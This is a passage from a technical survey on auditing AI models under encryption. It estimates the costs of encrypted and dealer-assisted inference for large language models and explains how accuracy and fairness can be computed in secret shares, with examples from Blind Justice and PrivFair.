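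A CKKS ciphertext starts with a large modulus, the number at which its arithmetic wraps around. Each multiplication shrinks the modulus, and when it gets too small, the owner has to bootstrap the ciphertext. Suppose the modulus has shrunk to 100 and the hidden value is 3. The owner first reinterprets the ciphertext under a large modulus, which adds an unknown multiple of 100 to the hidden value, making it, say, 403. The owner then removes the 400 by evaluating, under encryption, a polynomial that approximates the remainder on division by 100.

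With the settings in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapping itself takes 15 successive multiplications and leaves 13 for the model. A transformer uses these up quickly, and Jayashankar and colleagues count 5,890 bootstraps in one run of Llama-3-8B on 128 tokens. They measured 14.5 milliseconds for a single bootstrap on one GPU, so the bootstraps would take about 85 seconds of a 241-second run.

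### Softmax from squares

Attention scores can vary widely, which makes it hard to approximate the exponential in softmax with a polynomial. Subtracting the largest score first, as BumbleBee does, would require comparisons. Fan and colleagues instead use a method that starts with smaller scores. If yᵢ are the proportions that softmax gives for the scores xᵢ, then the proportions for doubled scores are

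softmax(2x)ᵢ = yᵢ² / (y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ²).

If the scores are 4 and 0, the owner divides them by 4 to get 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring both and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives 0.881 and 0.119, which is the softmax of 2 and 0. Repeating the step gives 0.982 and 0.018, the softmax of 4 and 0. The polynomial that approximates the exponential therefore only has to be accurate between 0 and 1, instead of between 0 and 4.

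The divisions require further approximations, and a few extreme values widen the range the polynomials must cover, which slows the computation for all the other values. Fan and colleagues adopt two remedies from *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026). One rotates the weights to spread large values over many positions without changing the model's function. The other puts a fixed public prefix before the prompt to absorb the extreme values that tend to appear at the start of a text. An auditor would have to check that the prefix doesn't alter the answers.

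Approximations that work for one model can fail for another. When Yu and colleagues tested earlier systems on the ranges of values in Llama-3-8B, the approximations of layer normalisation from NEXUS and of softmax from MOAI, a 2025 system, gave useless results. They adopted the functions from THOR, which remained accurate. With these, Llama-3-8B scored 71.57 per cent on a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, compared with 71.32 per cent in an ordinary run.

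### Storing the weights

The owner leaves its weights unencrypted but must encode them as polynomials before multiplying ciphertexts by them. Programs usually repeat the same weights many times within a polynomial to avoid rotations later. Jayashankar and colleagues found that the encoded weights of Llama-3-8B would fill 112 TB, about 7,000 times the size of the ordinary model at two bytes per weight.

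Cerium reduces this to 982 GB without losing any information. If a pattern of weights repeats at a power-of-two interval, its encoded polynomial contains long runs of identical numbers. For example, a pattern of 128 weights that repeats across 32,768 slots produces 65,536 numbers with at most 256 distinct values. Cerium stores only the distinct values. The result still does not fit on the GPUs, so the program loads each layer's weights from ordinary memory while the previous layer is running.

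Fan and colleagues encode the weights during the run and reuse each encoded piece for several ciphertexts. Their method took 366 seconds on one H100 GPU and used 59 GB of its memory. A version based on THOR's method took 1,652 seconds.

### From hours to seconds

NEXUS (2025) was the first system to run a transformer with a single encrypted exchange. Its designers estimated the time for an 8-token prompt by adding up the times of separate layers. Jayashankar and colleagues scaled this estimate to 128 tokens and got 13,271 seconds, or about 3.7 hours, for Llama-3-8B on four A100 GPUs. Cerium took 155 seconds with the same number and type of GPUs. THOR, also from 2025, ran BERT-base in full on one A100 in 602 seconds. In a later test by You and colleagues, TurboFHE, which automatically plans how to divide such programs among GPUs, ran THOR's program on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds.

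The next table gives times for prefill, a language model's first pass over the prompt, which yields the first token of the answer. All results are for Llama-3-8B with 128 encrypted tokens.

| System | GPU type | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | H100 | 370 s | 62 s |
| Cerium | B200 | 241 s | 43 s |
| TurboFHE | H100 | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 21.6 s |

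TurboFHE's planning explains only a small part of its lead. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's own encrypted program on eight H100s, TurboFHE was 1.1 times faster. Most of the lead comes from Park and colleagues' method, which You and colleagues rebuilt from the published description. They cite a slightly faster time, 20 seconds, for the original.

Eight GPUs finish one prompt only about four times as fast as a single GPU. An auditor with many items could therefore process them about twice as fast by running a different item on each GPU instead of using all eight on one item at a time, provided the machine has enough memory.

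If FuseFSS kept slowing down at the same rate as prompts got longer, it would take about 16.5 seconds for 128 tokens and use about 260 GB of keys. By that estimate, FuseFSS with two GPUs and a dealer would be a little faster than TurboFHE with eight GPUs. But the encrypted approach doesn't require trusting anyone outside the audit, and a slow connection hardly affects it once the auditor has sent its evaluation keys.

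Encrypted inference is still much slower than ordinary inference. On one B200, Cerium took about 12,000 times as long as an ordinary run of the same prefill, which takes 0.02 seconds. Many benchmark prompts also exceed the 128-token limit, so Jayashankar and colleagues checked their Llama run with multiple-choice questions instead of standard benchmarks. Park and colleagues' method accepts longer prompts if some of the tokens are public, so an auditor could leave general instructions unencrypted and hide only the test question.

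### The cost of a long answer

Prefill is enough for a one-letter answer, but a longer answer takes another run of the model for each additional token. Ordinary systems speed up these runs by caching the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model processes only the newest token.

Under encryption, a short input saves much less time. One token in Llama-3-8B is represented by 4,096 values, while a ciphertext in Cachemir has 32,768 slots and takes as long to process when seven eighths of them are empty. Cachemir fills the empty slots with copies of the token's values, so the owner can multiply them by several parts of a weight matrix at once. It also keeps an encrypted cache. Yu and colleagues estimate 1.61 minutes per token on one A100, with 512 tokens of text in total, by adding up the times of the model's components instead of timing a complete answer. At that rate, a 200-token answer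 would take over five hours.

That estimate may be optimistic. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Cachemir and estimated 8.16 minutes per token for the same model, text length and type of GPU. Both figures are sums of component times, not measurements of a complete run, and the fivefold difference between them makes any estimate for a whole answer very uncertain.

Their own system, ROSETTA, is 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than their version of Cachemir. It combines CKKS with a second encryption scheme, TFHE, which handles one number at a time but can compute any function by table lookup. Softmax over 1,024 scores needs 1,024 exponentials but only one reciprocal, that of their sum. On a CPU, this softmax took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 with TFHE alone, and 22.2 with CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the reciprocal. ROSETTA also divides the lookup table into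 segments to make the reciprocal more accurate.

In these systems, the auditor has to decrypt the result after every token, choose the next token and send it back encrypted. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) let the owner's machine choose the token under encryption, so the auditor can stay offline until the answer is complete. They ran GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, on one H100. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each later token took 544. Each bootstrap took 368 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 in Cerium's separate test on an H100, so faster encryption software could probably shorten these times considerably.

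Letting the auditor choose each token would have saved only 2.2 per cent of the server's time. The auditor would have had to stay online for 4.7 hours to receive 16 tokens, but an organisation that can leave a computer running could do this easily. A disadvantage of encrypted selection for audits is that the owner's machine cannot detect when the model has finished its answer, so the parties must fix the number of tokens beforehand.

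Small errors can also change the generated text. Kanpak and Unat tried prompts of every length from 40 to 52 tokens on a small test model. Encrypted and ordinary inference produced the same tokens at every length except 48, where the first token differed.

A dealer may be more useful here. In the FuseFSS results, LLaMA-3.1-8B takes about 4.7 seconds and 57 GB of keys, plus amounts of each that rise steadily with prompt length. If a version with a cache followed the same pattern, each new token would take about 5 seconds and 59 GB of keys. A 200-token answer would take about 16 minutes instead of hours, but the dealer would have to supply nearly 12 TB of keys.

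There are few actual runs with models above 8 billion parameters. Sigma's run with a 13-billion-parameter model relied on a dealer. For fully encrypted inference on Llama-3-70B, Kanpak and Unat give only a projection based on the number of bootstraps, which is 15,668 per token with an encrypted cache and a short prompt. At their measured speed, the bootstraps alone would take about 1.6 hours per token.

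## What a benchmark-sized audit of an 8-billion-parameter model would cost

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its questions are public, so an auditor has no reason to hide them, but a secret test of the same size is a useful example. If every answer is a single letter, the test costs 14,042 times the measured cost of one run.

| System and prompt length | Hardware | One question | All 14,042 questions |
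|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee, 8 tokens | Two cloud machines without GPUs | 7.96 min, 6.27 GB of traffic | 78 days, 88 TB |
| FuseFSS, 64 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000s and a dealer | 10.6 s, 160 GB of keys | 41 hours, 2.2 PB |
| TurboFHE, 128 tokens | Eight H100s sharing each question | 25.3 s | 99 hours |
| TurboFHE, 128 tokens | Eight H100s with a question each | 94.5 s | 46 hours |
| No encryption, 128 tokens | One H100 | 0.03 s | 7 minutes |

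BumbleBee ran LLaMA-7B, and the other systems ran versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last row uses a measurement by Jayashankar and colleagues.

With TurboFHE, the test takes 790 GPU-hours if eight GPUs share each question and 369 if each GPU handles separate questions. The second arrangement costs $369 for every dollar of hourly rent per GPU. An auditor who wants to inspect the code could use Fan and colleagues' open-source system, but at 366 seconds per question, the test would take about 1,430 GPU-hours.

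On a single H100, TurboFHE takes about 3,000 times as long as an ordinary run. The gap is wider in practice because ordinary servers process many prompts at once. Jayashankar and colleagues leave batching encrypted requests to future work because each request needs so much memory.

### What the estimate assumes

The rows use different prompt lengths, and hardly any exam question fits in BumbleBee's 8 tokens. When Lu and colleagues doubled the GPT-2 prompt from 64 to 128 tokens, the time rose from 1.48 to 3.06 minutes and the traffic from 2.77 to 6.61 GB. If LLaMA-7B slowed down similarly, a 64-token question would take about an hour, and the whole test would take around 20 months and at least 700 TB of traffic.

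At an estimated 16.5 seconds per 128-token input, FuseFSS would need 64 hours and 3.7 PB of keys for the audit. That is 129 GPU-hours, not counting the dealer's work. TurboFHE needs no dealer, but at the same input length and on the same type of GPU it would take 333 GPU-hours, between two and three times as many.

The table leaves out worked examples. Evaluators often put five solved questions before each MMLU question, which makes the prompt several times longer. *FuseFSS* reports runs with 16 to 64 tokens, in which each extra token added about 0.09 seconds and 1.6 GB of keys. At that rate, 500 tokens of examples would add 46 seconds and 800 GB of keys to every question. The true figures are probably higher, because attention compares every token with every other. BERT-base took 4.6 times as long with four times as many tokens (512 instead of 128).

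In a fully encrypted run, the auditor could leave the examples public. But the timings in You et al. include only two public tokens, so the time needed for a long public prefix would have to be measured separately.

Some questions are also much longer than others, and the owner can see the length of an encrypted prompt. An auditor who wants to hide the lengths has to pad every question to the length of the longest, so every question takes as much computation as that one.

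The network matters most for the interactive systems. *FuseFSS* projects the time over a network as

T = C + 2B/W + R · d,

where C is the computing time, B the data each party sends, W the bandwidth, R the number of message rounds and d the delay per round. For BERT-base over a connection with 400 megabytes per second and a 4-millisecond delay, this gives 1.0 seconds of computing, 4.5 of data transfer and about 4.5 of waiting. The waiting time implies about 1,100 rounds.

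The total of 9.9 seconds is nearly nine times the 1.15 seconds measured on a single machine. If the Llama run slowed down by the same factor, the 41 hours would become about 15 days. The parties could avoid most of the waiting by running many questions in parallel.

Delivering a dealer's keys requires a much faster connection. To keep the two GPUs busy, the dealer must deliver 160 GB every 10.6 seconds, or about 120 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, delivering the keys for the whole test would take 208 days. Lu and colleagues raise the same objection to Sigma, whose keys for one run of BERT-large would take about 12 minutes to deliver at that speed. The dealer could generate keys fast enough to stay ahead of the test, since each question's keys take 6.6 seconds to generate.

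The GPU figures are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the actual price, because neither set of timings includes full protection for the owner's weights.

### Testing a random sample

An auditor who needs only an overall score can test a random sample. Suppose the model answers a share p of all the questions correctly, and the auditor wants the score on the sample to fall within a margin m of p in 95 per cent of samples. The number of questions it needs is

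n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m².

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so this is the safe assumption before the test. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 385 questions, and a margin of 2 points requires 2,401. For a model that gets 90 per cent right, 139 questions would be enough for the 5-point margin. The formula is for an unlimited pool of questions. Correcting for a pool of 14,042 lowers 385 to 375 and 2,401 to about 2,050.

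| System | 2,401 questions (within 2 points) | 385 questions (within 5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee, 8 tokens | 13 days, 15 TB | 51 hours, 2.4 TB |
| FuseFSS, 64 tokens | 7.1 hours, 384 TB of keys | 1.1 hours, 62 TB of keys |
| TurboFHE, one question per H100 | 63 GPU-hours | 10 GPU-hours |
| No encryption | 72 seconds | 12 seconds |

With eight H100s, the 385 questions would take about an hour and 20 minutes. That much GPU time is a minor expense for a company or a public institute. FuseFSS still needs 62 TB of keys, which would take almost six days to send at 1 gigabit per second.

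The smaller sample contains about seven questions per subject, too few for separate subject scores. MMLU has only about 246 questions per subject on average, so an auditor who wants to report on each subject would have to run nearly all of them.

When an audit compares two models, the margin on the difference between their scores can reach 7 points if each model gets its own sample of 385 questions. Giving both models the same questions helps narrow the margin, because a question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the margin falls to about 4.5 points.

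Sampling also makes small errors in the encrypted computation less important. *FuseFSS* reports accuracy changes of up to 0.6 points in its tests. These are negligible beside a margin of 5 points, but could matter in a full run meant to distinguish two models with similar scores.

### Longer answers

Free-text answers require far more computation, since every token takes another pass through the model. The table below extends two estimates to such answers. The encrypted column uses Yu and colleagues' estimate of 1.61 minutes per token on one A100 GPU. The dealer column assumes 4.8 seconds and 59 GB of keys per token, which FuseFSS might need if a cache of earlier tokens were added to it.

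| Length of answer | Fully encrypted, per answer | Fully encrypted, 385 answers | With a dealer, per answer | With a dealer, 385 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 8 hours | 3,100 GPU-hours | 24 minutes, 18 TB of keys | 6.5 days, 6.8 PB of keys |
| 5,000 tokens | 5.6 days | 52,000 GPU-hours | 6.7 hours, 295 TB of keys | 108 days, 114 PB of keys |

An encrypted audit with answers of a few hundred tokens takes a lot of computation but is possible. Eight GPUs would finish 385 answers in about 16 days. If the auditor accepted a margin of error of 10 percentage points, it would need only 97 answers and about 780 GPU-hours. Under the less favourable estimate in *ROSETTA*, the 385 answers would take about 15,700 GPU-hours.

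Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes the cost prohibitive for most audits. The encrypted cache can also outgrow a GPU's memory. Yu and colleagues report that it takes about 17 GB for 1,024 tokens, so 5,000 tokens would need about 83 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. Each token would also take longer than estimated, because the estimate assumes a text of only 512 tokens and attention has to cover a cache that grows with the text.

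An auditor can't simply cut the reasoning short, because a reasoning model may score much worse without it. The auditor would then be measuring a weaker system than the one being sold.

Hybrid protocols are another way to generate text. *CryptoGen* uses two layouts for its encrypted cache, one for the prompt and one for the generated tokens. With a single layout, the parties would either waste most of each ciphertext on padding or re-encode the cache at every step. Using two avoids both problems, but the parties still have to exchange messages for every new token.

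### Models with 70 billion parameters and more

None of the systems in the tables has run a model with 70 billion parameters, so the running times can only be projected. If TurboFHE's time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one 128-token question would take about 14 minutes on an H100, and 385 questions would take about 88 GPU-hours. Das and colleagues project 2.3 hours per token for BumbleBee, which gives 37 days for the same number of questions.

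The estimate for encrypted inference assumes the GPUs can load the weights fast enough. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed the encoded weights of the 8-billion-parameter model to 982 GB, and their H100 machine had 2 TB of system memory. At the same ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 8.6 TB. The owner could spread the weights over several machines or encode them during the run, as Fan and colleagues do, but their system is much slower than TurboFHE.

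With a dealer, the number of keys depends mainly on how many hidden values pass through the nonlinear functions. Llama-3-70B has about five times as many of these values as the 8-billion-parameter model, because it has 80 layers instead of 32 and each layer is twice as wide. A 64-token question would need around 800 GB of keys, and a sample of 385 questions about 300 TB. At eight bytes per number, each party would also store about 560 GB of shared or masked weights, several times the memory of the GPUs used for FuseFSS.

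Accuracy is harder to predict than running time, because approximations that work for one model can fail on another. Someone would have to recheck them for every new model before an auditor could rely on the score.

### Hiding which experts a model uses

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network called the router sends each token to one or a few of them. An ordinary server skips the rest, so the model can have far more parameters without a proportional increase in computation.

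This shortcut leaks information about the question to an owner who sees which weights the computation uses, because the choice of expert depends on the token. The parties could hide the choice by running every expert and keeping only the right result, but then they would lose the savings.

*SecMoE* describes a way to select an expert's weights under encryption. The parties first compute a hidden list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for each other expert. The owner multiplies each expert's weights by the matching encrypted entry and adds the results. Suppose two experts have the weights 3 and 7 in the same position, and the hidden list is (0, 1). The owner computes 3 × 0 + 7 × 1 under encryption and gets an encrypted 7, without knowing which expert it came from. The parties then run only that expert. The multiplication is slower because the weights are now encrypted as well as the input,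 but the parties do it once instead of once for every expert.

The largest test used a version of Switch-Base, a language model from Google, with 128 experts and 7 billion parameters. On 8 tokens, SecMoE took 12.1 minutes and used 2.9 GB of traffic. BumbleBee, which has to run every expert, took 32.3 minutes and used 19.1 GB. A sample of 385 questions of that length would take SecMoE a little over three days.

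By comparison, BumbleBee ran LLaMA-7B, an ordinary model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token, in 7.96 minutes on similar machines. Hiding the choice of expert therefore seems to remove most of the speed advantage that a mixture of experts has on an ordinary server, although the two models differ in other ways too.

The test also used only one expert per token, while many current models combine several. The researchers could not test 256 experts because the machines ran out of memory. *FuseFSS* would need additional protocols for the router because its compiler doesn't cover picking the largest values from a list.

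Giving up some secrecy makes the problem easier. *CipherGenome* (2026) runs a mixture-of-experts model for genetic data under encryption. The model has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time. The system reveals to the servers which expert each job needs, and the client holds all the weights outside the experts. It is not designed to protect any weights. This may suit a hospital that uses a public model, but in an audit it would expose the owner's model and reveal something about the auditor's questions.

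### Agents that use outside tools

An agent works through a task in steps. It writes a command for a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, then reads the result and decides what to do next. None of the papers discussed here runs such a task under encryption.

A task with 40 steps and 250 generated tokens per step requires 10,000 tokens, which would take about 11 days to generate on one GPU at 1.61 minutes per token. The encrypted cache would grow to about 166 GB. The model would also have to process the tools' output, which can be much longer than the text it generates.

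The tools raise a separate problem because an ordinary tool needs an unencrypted command. The auditor could decrypt each command, run the tool on its own computer and encrypt the result for the next step. This would work for a code interpreter or a set of test files. A live web search would reveal the query to the search company, and the query may contain part of the secret task. If the tool belongs to the model owner, such as its own search index, the owner would see the query unless the parties also ran the tool under a cryptographic protocol.

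Even if the auditor ran all the tools, the owner could count the steps and see the length of each message. Padding every task to the same number of steps would hide this, but the auditor would then pay as much for every task as for the longest one.

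## Blind Justice and PrivFair: computing accuracy and fairness without revealing single predictions

In ordinary secure inference, the auditor receives the model's answer to every test item and could use them to imitate the model. If the auditor only needs a score, the parties can grade the answers inside the protocol and reveal only the total. Fairness audits give the parties another reason to do this, because the test records may describe real people whose ethnicity or health neither party should see.

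### Marking answers that nobody can read

After the last layer, the parties hold shares of one number for each possible answer. The model's answer is the one with the highest number, and finding it is called argmax. For a question with options A to D, the parties compare A with B and C with D, then compare the two winners. Each comparison tests the sign of a difference, as ReLU does, and leaves the result in shares.

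The auditor also enters the correct answer as shares. The parties subtract it from the model's answer and test whether the difference is zero. This gives them shares of a bit that is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The parties must exchange messages to compute the argmax and the equality test, but not to add up the bits. Suppose the test has three questions and the parties compute modulo 100.

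| | Auditor's share | Owner's share | Hidden result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 55 | 46 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 30 | 71 | 1 |
| Total | 67 | 35 | 2 |

Each party adds up its own column. The owner then sends 35 to the auditor, who adds it to 67 modulo 100 and gets 2, the number of correct answers. The auditor cannot tell which two answers were correct. With 10,000 questions, the owner would still send only one number at the end, but the parties would need a larger modulus.

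This marking adds little work, since it needs only three comparisons and an equality test, while the model needs millions of nonlinear operations. Marking is less convenient when the owner runs the whole model under homomorphic encryption. The owner can mask the encrypted results to turn them into shares, as in Gazelle, but the auditor then has to come online for the comparisons.

The parties also have to agree on the scoring rules beforehand. For example, LLaMA 65B scores 63.7 on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8 with another, according to *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a proposal for a common format for test results. An auditor who sees only the total score could not tell that the testing program caused the difference.

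### Accuracy, demographic parity and equalised odds

Fairness audits compare the results for different groups of people. Let y be the correct label of a record, ŷ the model's prediction and a the person's group, each either 0 or 1. Three common measures are:

- Accuracy by group: the share of predictions in each group for which ŷ = y.
- Demographic parity: P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1), so both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate.
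- Equalised odds: P(ŷ = 1 | y, a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | y, a = 1) for y = 0 and for y = 1, so both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

Suppose a lender's model decides on 250 loan applications, and y = 1 means that the applicant would repay.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (TP) | 80 | 12 |
| Would repay, refused (FN) | 20 | 8 |
| Would default, approved (FP) | 20 | 3 |
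| Would default, refused (TN) | 80 | 27 |
| Accuracy, (TP + TN) / all | 160/200 = 80% | 39/50 = 78% |
| Approval rate, (TP + FP) / all | 100/200 = 50% | 15/50 = 30% |
| True positive rate, TP / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 20/100 = 20% | 3/30 = 10% |

The model is almost equally accurate for both groups, but it approves far fewer applicants in group 1, including those who would repay.

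The parties can compute all eight counts from shares. A false positive in group 1, for example, has y = 0, ŷ = 1 and a = 1, so the parties add up (1 − y) · ŷ · a over all the records. Each term equals ŷa − yŷa. Once they have the products yŷ, ya, ŷa and yŷa for a record, they can get its contribution to every count by adding and subtracting.

The parties can calculate the percentages by dividing the hidden counts inside the protocol, or they can reveal the counts and divide them normally. Dividing inside the protocol hides little from an auditor who knows the group sizes. For example, if the auditor knows that group 1 has 50 members, a rate of 30 per cent means 15 approvals.

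Division matters more when the recipient doesn't know the group sizes. *Enabling Privacy-preserving Model Evaluation in Federated Learning via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) discusses AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The AUC's denominator is the number of positive cases multiplied by the number of negative ones. If this product is revealed as 77, the two counts are almost certainly 7 and 11.

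If the auditor only needs a pass or a fail, the parties can avoid division. For example, the test may require the lower approval rate to be at least 80 per cent of the higher one. To compare 15/50 with 0.8 × 100/200, the parties multiply both sides by 50 × 200 and compare 3,000 with 4,000. The model fails because 3,000 is smaller, and the parties reveal only the one bit that records this result.

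### Blind Justice: a regulator who cannot see the sensitive data

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) presents a fairness audit with three kinds of participants. The modeller has a secret model, and the regulator wants to check it. The audit needs data from users, who don't want to reveal sensitive attributes such as race to the modeller or the regulator.

Each user splits the sensitive attribute, z, into two secret shares, one for the regulator and one for the modeller. For certification, the users also send the regulator their other data unencrypted. The modeller and the regulator then jointly check the model, and both learn whether it passed. The protocol assumes they are semi-honest and do not collude. Kilbertus and colleagues say hiding the users' other data too would only double the computation.

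The test is based on the p%-rule, which requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least p per cent of the higher one. Computing it exactly would take a hidden comparison for every user, so the protocol uses an approximation for linear models. Such a model gives each person a score and accepts those with a positive score. If sᵢ is the score of person i, and z̄ is the average of the sensitive attribute over all n people, the model passes when

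|(z₁ − z̄)s₁ + (z₂ − z̄)s₂ + … + (zₙ − z̄)sₙ| / n ≤ c,

where c is the permitted limit. This takes multiplications and additions, with only one comparison at the end.

A model can satisfy the approximation and still break the actual rule. Suppose three people in one group have scores of 9, −1 and −1, and three in the other have 3, 2 and 2. Each group's scores add up to 7, so the left-hand side is zero and the model passes whatever the limit is. Yet it accepts one person in the first group and all three in the second.

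On a laptop, certification took 0.25 to 0.83 seconds, not counting preprocessing, for five datasets with 512 to 65,536 people. These times are for logistic regression, a simple linear model, with at most 62 input features. Training a fair model with the same protocol took 1 to 111 minutes.

During certification, the parties also compute a fingerprint of the weights without revealing the weights to the regulator. If a user later disputes a decision, the modeller enters its model again, and the protocol checks it against the fingerprint and recomputes the decision. This exposes a modeller who has switched to a model that treats this user differently.

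### PrivFair: hiding the model, the records and the predictions

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) is a software library for the audit described at the start of this section. An investigator enters secret test records with their labels and groups, a company enters a secret model, and only the investigator receives the result. The library computes demographic parity, equalised odds, accuracy by group, and equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates.

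The two parties can run the protocol themselves or pass shares to three outside servers, of which at most one may be dishonest. Pentyala and colleagues tested both arrangements against semi-honest and malicious parties. They checked demographic parity for a credit-scoring model with 47 parameters on 200 records, and equalised odds for an image network with 1.48 million parameters that sorted 56 pictures of faces into seven emotions. The reported times include preprocessing.

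| Arrangement | Credit model, 200 records | Image network, 56 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, semi-honest | 3.3 s | 1.6 hours |
| Two parties, malicious | 4 min | 11.9 hours |
| Three servers, semi-honest | 1.4 s | 30 s |
| Three servers, malicious | 6.4 s | 3.3 min |

In the slowest run, the parties needed 42,516 seconds to compute the predictions and 229 seconds to turn them into fairness figures, so hiding the individual predictions added about half a per cent to the time. Most of those 229 seconds may be fixed overhead, because the audit of accuracy by group was only three seconds faster, although it needs one equality test per picture instead of fourteen.

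Kilbertus and colleagues call division "prohibitively expensive", and they chose batch sizes that are powers of two so that they could divide by dropping binary digits. *PrivFair* divides secret values only four times per class, after all the counting, whereas training a model would require such division at every step.

Pentyala and colleagues report that the encrypted models gave the same labels as ordinary ones, so the fairness figures were also the same. The results may not match for a large language model, because the approximations discussed earlier can change some answers.

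The published pseudocode for equalised odds appears to contain a misprint. It starts two of the counts for the unprotected group from the totals for the protected group. An investigator who saw only the final rates would be unlikely to notice such a mistake in a real program, so the parties should first test the program on public data.

### Fairness monitoring and proofs since 2025

The largest test since then concerns hiring. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with the job platform InfoJobs, in which the platform and an independent organisation hold shares of applicants' sensitive attributes. If applicants decline to give theirs, the system creates shares of −1 instead, so the platform cannot tell who took part, and the protocol leaves these values out of the counts. In a check with up to 10,000 synthetic applicants, the results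 differed from those of an ordinary calculation by about a billionth.

The monitoring run covered 1.78 million applications and took about 46 minutes on a computing cluster. It was much faster than *PrivFair* because the platform already knew its own model's outputs and the protocol only had to hide the applicants' groups. The company also acted as the independent organisation, so the result is weak evidence of the delays to expect between two real organisations.

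Applicants would have to trust whoever takes that role. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe for *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* and found that they trusted research centres more than commercial companies.

Other recent systems differ in what each party keeps secret. In *FairZK* (2025), the model owner publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner then gives the auditor a proof that the model meets a fairness limit, rather than a count of the model's answers. The test data can also stay secret if the data owner proves that it calculated certain summary statistics correctly.

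In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), the owner labels a large set of records, and the auditor retrieves the ones it wants without revealing which. This makes it harder for an owner to behave well only on the audited records. But the owner sees the whole set, so the method would not prevent it from training on a secret benchmark.

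### Small groups and audits that differ by one item

A total hides single predictions only if it covers enough of them. If a group has one member, its approval rate reveals that person's prediction. A larger group doesn't always help, because an approval rate of zero reveals the prediction for every member.

The parties can set a minimum group size and check it inside the protocol before opening a rate. They must also prevent the recipient from working out a withheld figure by subtraction. In the loan example, opening the total number of correct predictions (199) and the number in group 0 (160) would reveal the number in group 1 (39).

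Small groups also make the figures unreliable. The true positive rates in the example differ by 20 points, but group 1 contains only 20 people who would repay, and the margin of error on the difference is about 23 points. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend. The model's actual bias against Black defendants was about 7 percentage points, but the bias appeared to go the other way in over 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and in a quarter of samples of 500. Combining attributes, such as age and gender, makes the groups even smaller.

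Two audits can reveal a prediction that neither reveals alone. If the auditor repeats the audit without one of the 250 loan applications and the number of correct predictions falls from 199 to 198, the model must have been right about that application. An auditor could even learn whether the model is right about a particular record in a single audit by entering 250 copies of it, since the owner cannot see the records.

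The party that receives a fairness score can similarly use it to find out a person's group. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) considers model developers who know the test records but not the groups. The developers can submit a model that accepts only one person. With groups of 200 and 50 people, the smaller group's approval rate minus the larger group's is 2 percentage points if that person belongs to the smaller group, and −0.5 points otherwise. Less conspicuously, they can submit two normal models that differ only in their prediction for that person, and compare the scores.

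To prevent such comparisons, the parties can fix the set of items in advance and limit the number of audits, or they can add random noise to the score.

### Who receives the score

The parties choose who learns the result by choosing who receives the final shares. In *Blind Justice*, both sides learn it; in *PrivFair*, only the investigator does; and in the hiring system, the platform sees it on a dashboard. If the test records are secret from the model owner, sending the score only to the auditor gives the owner the least information about them.

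However, the owner then has to trust the auditor to report the score correctly. In the three-question example, the auditor could claim that its share was 68 instead of 67 and report three correct answers. To prevent this, both parties could exchange commitments to their final shares before opening them. If the owner later disputed the score, the auditor would have to reveal the share it had committed to.

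### Answers in free text

An equality test works for a letter or a number but not for an essay. Even a correct short answer can fail the test, because "1,000" and "1000" are different strings of tokens. The auditor can list several acceptable answers and have the protocol test each one, but this is practical only if the list is short.

For longer answers, the parties could run a second language model as a hidden grader. Its input would be the question, the marking instructions and the tested model's answer, which would stay in shares. The parties would compare the grader's scores for "correct" and "incorrect" and add the resulting bit to the total. None of the systems discussed here has done this.

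The grader would probably add little time or key material, because it reads the whole answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. By the earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model with a dealer, writing a 300-token answer takes 24 minutes and 18 TB of keys. Based on the *FuseFSS* figures, a grader of the same size would probably need about 50 seconds and 860 GB of keys to read 500 tokens, or somewhat more because attention slows down on long texts.

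If the owner's model and the grader divide text into tokens differently, the parties have to convert the hidden answer from one vocabulary to the other. A public grader would take less computation to run than a secret one, but the owner could train its model to write answers that this grader scores highly. The auditor would also have to check the grader against human judgement, which requires some answers that people can read.

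If a human grades the answers, the model owner must accept that someone on the auditor's side will read them. In the 2026 pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, staff of the auditing organisation AVERI decrypted and graded the outputs.

### What auditors lose without the errors

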